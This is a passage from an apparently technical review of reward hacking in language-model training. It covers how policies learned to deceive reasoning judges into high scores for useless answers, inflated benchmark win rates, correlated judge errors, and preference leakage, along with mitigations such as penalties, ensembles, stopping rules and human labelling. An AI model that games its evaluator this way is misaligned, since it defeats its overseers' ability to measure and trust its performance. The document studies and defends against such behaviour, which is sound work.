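With judges that didn't reason, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies reached the top training score of 9, while their gold scores rose to a peak and then fell steeply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four weights tested.

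With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, training scores again approached the maximum, but gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. These curves alone would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 answers from one of these policies, the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to deceive the judge into giving high scores to answers that didn't do what the user had asked. The late jump in gold scores probably came when the policies learned to do this. The gold judge's instructions already warned about answers crafted to win a high score, and rewriting them several times to target this pattern made no difference.

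Another judge, GPT-4.1, also overrated the same answers on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark where it compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The table shows win rates in percent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
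| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that scores single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus ranked above much stronger ones in creative writing with answers that were useless to the person asking. GPT-4.1 was not used to train it, and the benchmark used different prompts and, for the single-answer judge, a different grading method. The deception carried over less well for the policies built on the two Qwen models, which scored lower on Arena-Hard.

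### Why the gold scores rose

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria the gold judge wrote for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
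| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | collapsed in the same way |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | fell more severely than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | higher, but on average below the next row |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement, at 89.7, still produced policies whose gold scores collapsed. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's static accuracy doesn't predict whether a policy will exploit that judge. The important factor was long reasoning learned from the gold judge. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned without this training produced only small gains in gold score.

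Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable, but the results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably picks up its blind spots, so a policy that exploits them gets higher scores from both. A judge trained only on the scores makes more errors of its own, and the gold judge gives lower scores to a policy that exploits those errors. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits this explanation. It was presumably a poorer copy, and the gold scores of policies trained with it peaked and then declined, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the gold judge was the only measure of quality in most of the runs.

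A judge that reasons also needs a lot of computation, at least as much as the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or nearly 7,700 processor-hours. Training against a judge that compares pairs took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers per prompt.

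### Using a panel as the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a panel of evaluators during training on school maths problems, where true accuracy is easy to check. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, graded its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with rewards based on the true answers. When training continued far beyond that, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed.

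Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral NeMo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found formulaic solutions that gave wrong answers but that most of the evaluators accepted.

To keep raising its reward, the policy had to find errors that the evaluators largely shared. The reward averages the logarithms of the evaluators' acceptance probabilities, so one very low probability reduces it sharply. A solution that three evaluators accept with 99% probability and the fourth with 1% earns −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for a solution that all four accept with 50% probability. However, the panel was weak, because all four models were small and one of them was the policy itself.

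### How many votes is a panel worth?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an LLM judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise and any bias that only one judge has, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Ensembles of reward models, which developers sometimes use as a safeguard in training, have the same limitation.

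Kohli measured how much judges share. If k judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. With independent errors it would be 1/k. The panel is therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

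Those figures come from a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the tests below, the models judge how two sentences are related or which of two explanations fits a story, and each item has labels from 100 people. The fourth test uses pairs of chatbot answers from the original RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

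| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (predicted) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 2.0 |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things slightly worse, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

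Panels are still useful when there are no human labels to show which judge is best, since on MNLI the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. Kohli reconciles the results with the earlier study by noting that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. The members of human panels aren't fully independent either. Panels of ten people, simulated from the collected labels, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

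In the earlier random-noise example, only half of any gain in score was real. Averaging nine scorers with independent errors would raise that share to 90%, but if their errors were correlated at 0.39, it would rise to only 69%. Even 69% is probably optimistic for long training runs, because averaging doesn't remove the errors the scorers share, and training then rewards the policy for exploiting them.

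Newer models show the same pattern. The three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated Jev's most confident errors about twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of them. No jury that took the median of the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Sampling one judge repeatedly is no better. In the study by Yang and colleagues, taking five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

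### Why judges make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But agreement was higher between models from the same company and, in a larger set of 349 open models, between those with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so judges' errors may grow more alike as the judges improve.

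When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers, less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. This effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. The method also underrated models more accurate than the judge, since they lost marks for being right where the judge was wrong.

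Similar training data is a likely cause, though this is hard to prove when companies don't publish their data. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is another likely cause and is easier to trace. Perplexity has released the training code for Decider, the second decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. The code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some training examples, and one of the LLM judges in the comparison was GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same series.

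Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how distillation can bias a judge. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, among other models, answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small *student* model on each set of answers. Then they compared the students' answers in pairs, using each of the large models as a judge. Preference leakage means that a judge favours the student that learned from it or from a related model. For one student, Li and colleagues calculate

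$$\text{leakage} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}$$

where $W_{\text{own}}$ is the student's win rate according to its own teacher and $\overline{W}$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give it. The final score averages this over both students. If each student won 62% of comparisons according to its own teacher but 38% according to the other one, the leakage would be 24%.

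| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

These figures are for students built on Mistral 7B. Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it isn't inevitable. It also depends on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for DPO. But leakage increased steadily with the share of training answers that came from the judge, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

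The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, yet a small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini. The judges therefore seem to respond to habits of style and format that the students picked up from their teachers. Telling the judges not to favour related models is unlikely to fix this, and the bias didn't shrink when Li and colleagues adjusted the prompt.

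Judges can also prefer their own answers, which is called self-preference. Li and colleagues found slight evidence of this by comparing AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by a preview version of GPT-4, with LMArena, where people vote. The GPT-4 preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues treat as its students, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Differences this small, in only four models, could have other causes.

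### What an independent evaluator would need

Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. A second evaluator helps if its errors differ from the training judge's on the answers that the optimised policy writes. To check this, a developer could have people grade a sample of those answers, pick out the ones that the training judge overrated, and count how often the second evaluator overrates them too.

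The evaluator should also not have helped train the policy, whether by writing its training answers, labelling its preference data or teaching the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the gold judge had taught the training judge, so it was poorly suited to detecting that judge's errors. The evaluator has to be accurate too, which is why chrF was a poor check on COMET.

Judges that use the same criteria also miss the same things, because none of them checks for what the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the stronger judge made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. For example, both tended to give full credit for partly met criteria. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the criteria preferred it to the original model, while judges asked for an overall verdict without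 the criteria preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Giving the training judge information it lacks may help more than adding judges. Rentschler and Roberts found that a panel of four evaluators without correct answers failed to prevent the collapse, but when they showed the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly in long runs. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so the extra information would usually have to come from people.

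None of these experiments trained a policy against a panel of frontier judges and then had people rate the results. Liu and colleagues trained against single judges with at most 14 billion parameters and collected no human ratings beyond their own reading of the answers. Newer models now outperform both judges that their policy exploited. Mahmoud and colleagues did use a frontier panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), but only to check answers that a policy had optimised for a different judge. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. This is good evidence that such a panel can detect when a policy has exploited a weaker judge, but it doesn't show how well the panel would resist exploitation by a policy trained against it for a thousand steps.

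## Can training be restrained so that the score keeps its meaning?

Even if no available judge can withstand unlimited optimisation, a developer can limit the optimisation or make the score harder to exploit. Training under such a restraint should improve the answers and leave the reward model working as a measure, so that a rise in its score means a matching rise in quality. It can do either without the other. In the invented best-of-n example, stopping exactly at the peak would give the largest possible gain in gold reward, 1.00, but the score would rise by 2.40.

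### The KL penalty

With the usual restraint, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

instead of the average score alone. The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, which includes any error in the score r. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to show that the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the error alone multiplies the answer's odds by about 7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.2.

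In the earlier example with four answers, D is the worthless answer that has a proxy score of 2 and that the starting policy gives one time in a thousand. The table shows the exact optimum in this example for different penalties.

| β | Share of D | Average score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 6.4% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
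| 0.2 | 29% | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.98 | 0.01 |

With the penalty coefficient β at 0.5 or above, quality rises and the score is nearly right. At 0.3, quality is higher still, but the score has begun to overstate it. The scores alone don't show where the true reward starts to fall.

A developer could estimate the last column without training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true reward R at the optimum equals a covariance under the starting policy:

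$$\text{true gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(R,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The developer would sample answers from the starting policy, have people judge them, and check whether the answers that training would favour are good. In the researchers' experiments, the estimates usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but more slowly when the penalty was weak. Those experiments used the same reward model for training and measurement, so they don't test how well the method predicts hacking. Rare answers would be a problem because a thousand samples would miss D 37% of the time, and the developer would then expect a true reward of almost 1 at β = 0.1.

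In the same study, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain in score per nat of KL divergence, but training with PPO, GRPO or DPO gained much less.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because a policy's gold reward depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point. But at any given distance, the runs with a penalty had higher *proxy* scores, so the score overstated quality by more. The penalty therefore failed the second test and made the reward model a slightly worse measure. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

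### Knowing when to stop

One way to decide when to stop training early is to have people rate the policy's answers at intervals and stop when the ratings fall, but this costs money. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no ratings during training.

Their rule uses the same geometry as the triangle of policies. A reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. Suppose the true reward's direction differs from the proxy's by an angle of at most θ, which is less than 90°. At first, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises too. Eventually it reaches an edge, where some probability has fallen to zero, and has to slide along it at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Once φ and θ add up to more than 90°, the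 policy could be moving away from what people want. The rule is therefore to stop when

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{gain per unit of distance straight uphill})$$

If θ is 30°, training stops when a step gains less than half as much as a step of the same length straight uphill.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ might begin to fall. The rule does well on the second test because, up to the stopping point, true reward never falls when the proxy rises, although the two may rise by different amounts.

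θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is hard to find. It is about 7° for answers A, B and C alone, but adding D widens it to about 95°. Beyond 90°, no improvement in the proxy guarantees an improvement in true reward, so a developer who knew the real angle couldn't safely train at all. A developer who estimated the angle from ordinary answers would get 7° and have no protection against D. The rule also requires distances between policies, which would be very hard to calculate over all the answers a language model can give.

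### A heavier penalty on unusual answers

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the idea of a penalty but change how it measures distance. They replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, this is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one, whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared grows much faster when a policy favours answers that used to be rare. If a policy always gives D, which originally had a probability of one in a thousand, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats but its chi-squared divergence is 999. The policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors by raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence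 of about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under the starting policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. This speaks directly to the second test, because it turns a rise in score into a guaranteed minimum rise in quality. For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ when no single answer has a noticeable probability. If scores follow a normal distribution and r is 0.9, best-of-4 raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations and quality by at least 0.59. Best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 and quality by at least 0.66. By best-of-64 the minimum has fallen below zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

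The guarantee depends on a precise value of r. In the four-answer example, r is 0.981, and the bound allows for a large loss if the policy always gives D. If r were estimated from a sample that happened to miss D, the estimate would be 0.993, and the bound would then wrongly imply a tiny gain.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where a large reward model stood in for true reward, training without a penalty lowered true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, so both penalties passed the first test. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better answers, though the chi-squared results varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a comparison run trained directly on the large reward model because they found that a policy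 could hack that model too.

### Ensembles

Penalties on distance treat all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. An *ensemble* of reward models can be more selective. Its members are trained on the same kind of data but start from different random weights, so their scores may differ on answers that the data don't cover. Developers can use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. This approach is called *pessimism* because it assumes that an uncertain answer is probably worse than it looks.

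Suppose five reward models score three answers to one prompt. The last column subtracts half the variance from the average.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| odd, off-topic | 4.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| padded, unhelpful | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

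One member scores the odd answer far too high. A plain average would rank it above the good answer, but both pessimistic rules rank it below. All five members score the padded answer too high, so it ranks first under every rule.

Comparing members in this way requires a shared zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

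In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, both pessimistic rules for combining the models' scores prevented any fall in gold reward, while the plain average did not. Final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, but this comparison favors the ensembles because gold reward with the single model had already peaked and begun to fall. With PPO, the pessimistic rules delayed the fall but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Preventing the fall with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as heavy, which noticeably reduced the improvement in gold reward.

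Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and found more hacking. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining worked best. When such an ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored its choice above an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

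Reinforcement learning still exploited the errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. The members didn't disagree about these features, so the spread of their scores didn't reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

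The difference in results probably comes from the kind of error. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which adds noise, while human labels also contain consistent biases that every ensemble member learns. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the average of all such reward models would produce, including any bias they share. The gap between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n members. More members also need more memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes.

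Ensembles do less well on the second test. Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a prompted LLM judge that did not use that data. The judge's ratings revealed more hacking, so the larger reward model probably overstated the improvement.

Caution before this kind of training may not help either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy by DPO with one of three penalty weights, then optimised it against the average score of three small reward models. The heaviest initial penalty led to the largest total gap between score and accuracy, 145.8 compared with 31.1 for the lightest. This is weak evidence, because there were only three settings and the measure divides each reward by its starting value. In one run the gap reached about minus three million, which suggests that a starting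 value was close to zero.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to best-of-n without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the policy. Its prediction error is low on familiar kinds of answer and high on unusual ones, so the error indicates how unusual an answer is. Best-of-n then subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

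They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the small network only on school maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selected by | School maths: best, final | Harder maths: best, final | Reasoning: best, final |
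|---|---|---|---|
| reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| familiarity alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The penalty clearly passes the first test on school maths, where quality at n = 512 is almost 10 points higher than with the reward model alone. But on the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score.

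One of their examples suggests that part of the improvement may come from formatting. Out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, the reward model gave its highest score to a long calculation that reached a wrong result and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Answers in the usual format look familiar, so the penalty lowers their scores less, and an automatic check needs that format to find the result. The method could also reject an excellent answer for being original, which matters more for advice or fiction than for school maths.

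In earlier work, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a chi-squared penalty into best-of-n sampling. According to Yu and colleagues, the penalty stops quality from falling as n grows but rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Yu and colleagues' own method hasn't been tested with reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to write wrong answers that look familiar. They also measured only whether the chosen answers were correct, so their experiments don't show whether the adjusted score would work as a measure.

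### Repairing the reward

All these methods leave the reward model's mistakes in place. A developer can instead ask people to compare the optimised policy's answers and use the results to correct the reward. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adds a learned correction g to the original proxy. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and fits g to all the preferences so far. Where the proxy ranked a pair correctly, the fitting discourages changes to the reward. Where the proxy was wrong, the fitting favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too high.

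They prove that if a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. Roughly, if it were worse, this would have shown up in the comparisons, and the corrected reward would have scored the reference policy higher. The proof makes the strong assumptions that people compare every pair of courses of action the two policies could take, judge each course by how far it falls short of the best possible one, and make no mistakes, and that the corrected reward agrees with all their judgements. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the corrected reward is then unhackable on the set of just these two policies, but further training can produce a policy outside that set.

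The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, and simulated preferences with some noise. In all four tasks, the method produced better policies than the reference policy, and after the first round of preferences no competing method did significantly better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran something close to the second test by training for longer on the finished reward. True performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task it eventually got worse, so the repair had corrected only the mistakes that earlier training had exposed.

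For language models, the closest evidence is the gold-judge simulation of iterated RLHF, in which the gains began to level off after three rounds. Repairing the reward model seems to suit the second test best when it is the last step. If a developer retrains the reward model on comparisons of the final policy's answers and then stops optimising, no policy has had a chance to exploit the new version. The retrained model should score those answers about as well as an ordinary reward model scores ordinary answers, though it should also inherit any bias that the labellers share.

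### Rubrics and checkable criteria

Developers can also ask the evaluator narrower questions. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "tells the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an LLM judge marks as met. Judging each criterion is easier than judging overall quality. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained this way with a strong judge improved on a separate medical benchmark, but its answers became less accurate and less concise.

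When a reward model scores only one property, the policy can raise its score by sacrificing properties that the model doesn't measure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward only for whether the source text supports the summary. Their reward models for this property were about 87% to 91% accurate on ordinary test data, compared with 66% to 71% for their reward models of overall summary quality. The policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain an unsupported claim but also tell the reader less. Ensembles of reward models helped little because every member rewarded this strategy, arguably correctly, since the source does support a vague summary.

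Automatic checks have a similar gap. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for a valid proof and for a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They also list rubric grading among the settings where policies learn to exploit a judge's blind spots.

Rubrics have a practical advantage on the second test. A developer can't tell from a reward model's score alone why it rose, but can see which criteria a judge newly credited when a rubric score rises, and can have people check a sample of those credits. If people reject 15% of them, the developer knows roughly how much of the rise came from the judge's mistakes. This check doesn't cover qualities missing from the rubric, so someone still has to read whole answers and judge them without the rubric.

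## How should reward-model scores be used and reported in an evaluation?

Restraints on training limit how much the policy exploits a reward model's errors, but the errors remain, so an evaluation has to measure how much they still inflate the score. The developer needs to know which evaluators shaped the policy, keep at least one evaluator out of that process, and have people judge the finished policy's answers. The human judgements matter most, and although statistical methods can combine them with the reward model's scores, this reduces the number of judgements needed by less than one might hope.

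### Record every evaluator that touched the policy

The developer should list every reward model, metric and LLM judge that influenced the policy, with its version and any instructions it received. This includes evaluators that filtered the training data, wrote or ranked example answers, supplied the reward, picked the checkpoint or selected among sampled answers, as well as those whose scores guided the choice of system prompt or temperature. The listed evaluators and closely related ones may overrate the policy's answers through metric interference.

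The list will usually have gaps. A developer who starts from another company's open model often can't find out which judges shaped it.

It also helps to settle the grading instructions before anyone sees results. Lail and Markham committed their one-sentence criteria to a code repository before collecting any data, so they could not adjust the criteria later to improve the scores.

At least one evaluator should stay off the list, ideally one with a different developer and different training data from the evaluators on it. Gehrmann wants researchers to use the same methods to build reward models and evaluation metrics, but warns against using one in place of the other.

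In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations of each text from open Qwen2.5 models and used CometKiwi only to choose one. They graded the chosen translations with six other metrics, two that count matching words or characters and four that are trained. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 texts per setting.

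The annotators confirmed that selection helped. Choosing from 1,024 candidates raised the average rating of the 3-billion-parameter model from 45.7 to 62.2, and of the 72-billion-parameter model from 69.4 to 74.6. For languages with plenty of training data, the word-matching metrics peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined, so using them would have understated the gain.

On English to Icelandic, the trained metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while the word-matching scores fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the selected translations often mixed in text from irrelevant languages such as Chinese. CometKiwi failed to detect this, and so did trained metrics that had no role in the selection. Of these, COMET and xCOMET are related to CometKiwi, but MetricX is not. A held-out evaluator can therefore miss the same errors as the one that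 selected the answers.

### Plot the training score against the held-out score

The developer should score answers to the same fixed prompts at every saved checkpoint with both the training reward model and the held-out evaluator. Their scales differ, so it helps to subtract each evaluator's mean score on the starting policy's answers and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. If the training score then rises further and further above the held-out score, this suggests that the policy is exploiting the training reward model, as it would in a comparison of two reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

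Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found clear examples of reward hacking in models that answer questions about images. In one run, the reward rose throughout training, but a much larger model used as a judge rated the trained model's answers almost one point lower than the starting model's on a ten-point scale. In another run, where the reward checked only the format of answers about charts, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

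Two rising curves are weaker evidence, because the gold judge's scores also rose in the experiment where a policy learned to deceive its reasoning judge.

The held-out curve also loses some of its value if the developer uses it to decide when to stop, because the developer has then used the held-out evaluator to help choose the policy. That evaluator therefore belongs on the list.

### Have people label the final policy's answers

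If all the automatic evaluators share an error, only human labellers can reveal it. The developer should draw prompts at random and generate answers for them to judge exactly as users would get them, including any best-of-n step. The labellers should not see the scores or which system wrote each answer. Hand-picking high-scoring answers is a good way to look for exploits, but it gives a misleading average rating.

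A random sample can easily miss rare failures. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 400 labelled answers will contain no dangerous ones 67% of the time. A separate search should therefore cover known weak points, such as the patterns that an exposure audit flags before training. Random sampling also doesn't correct labellers' biases.

### Prediction-powered inference

The developer now has a few hundred human labels and perhaps thousands of reward-model scores. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines a few careful measurements with many cheap predictions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it works for language models. If r is the reward model's score for an answer and h the human label, the estimate of true quality is

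$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j - r_j\right)$$

Evaluators can correct the reward model's average score on N unlabelled answers by adding the average difference between human and reward-model scores (human minus model) on n labelled answers. MINTADJUST, by contrast, corrects a score using only other metrics, so an error that all the metrics share remains in the result.

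Suppose people mark each answer as acceptable (1) or not (0), and the developer has converted the reward model's scores into predicted chances of acceptance. The predictions average 0.80 on 10,000 answers from the final policy. People label another 400 answers from that policy and accept 56% of them, while the predictions for those 400 average 0.79. The correction is 0.56 − 0.79 = −0.23, so the estimated acceptance rate is 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57.

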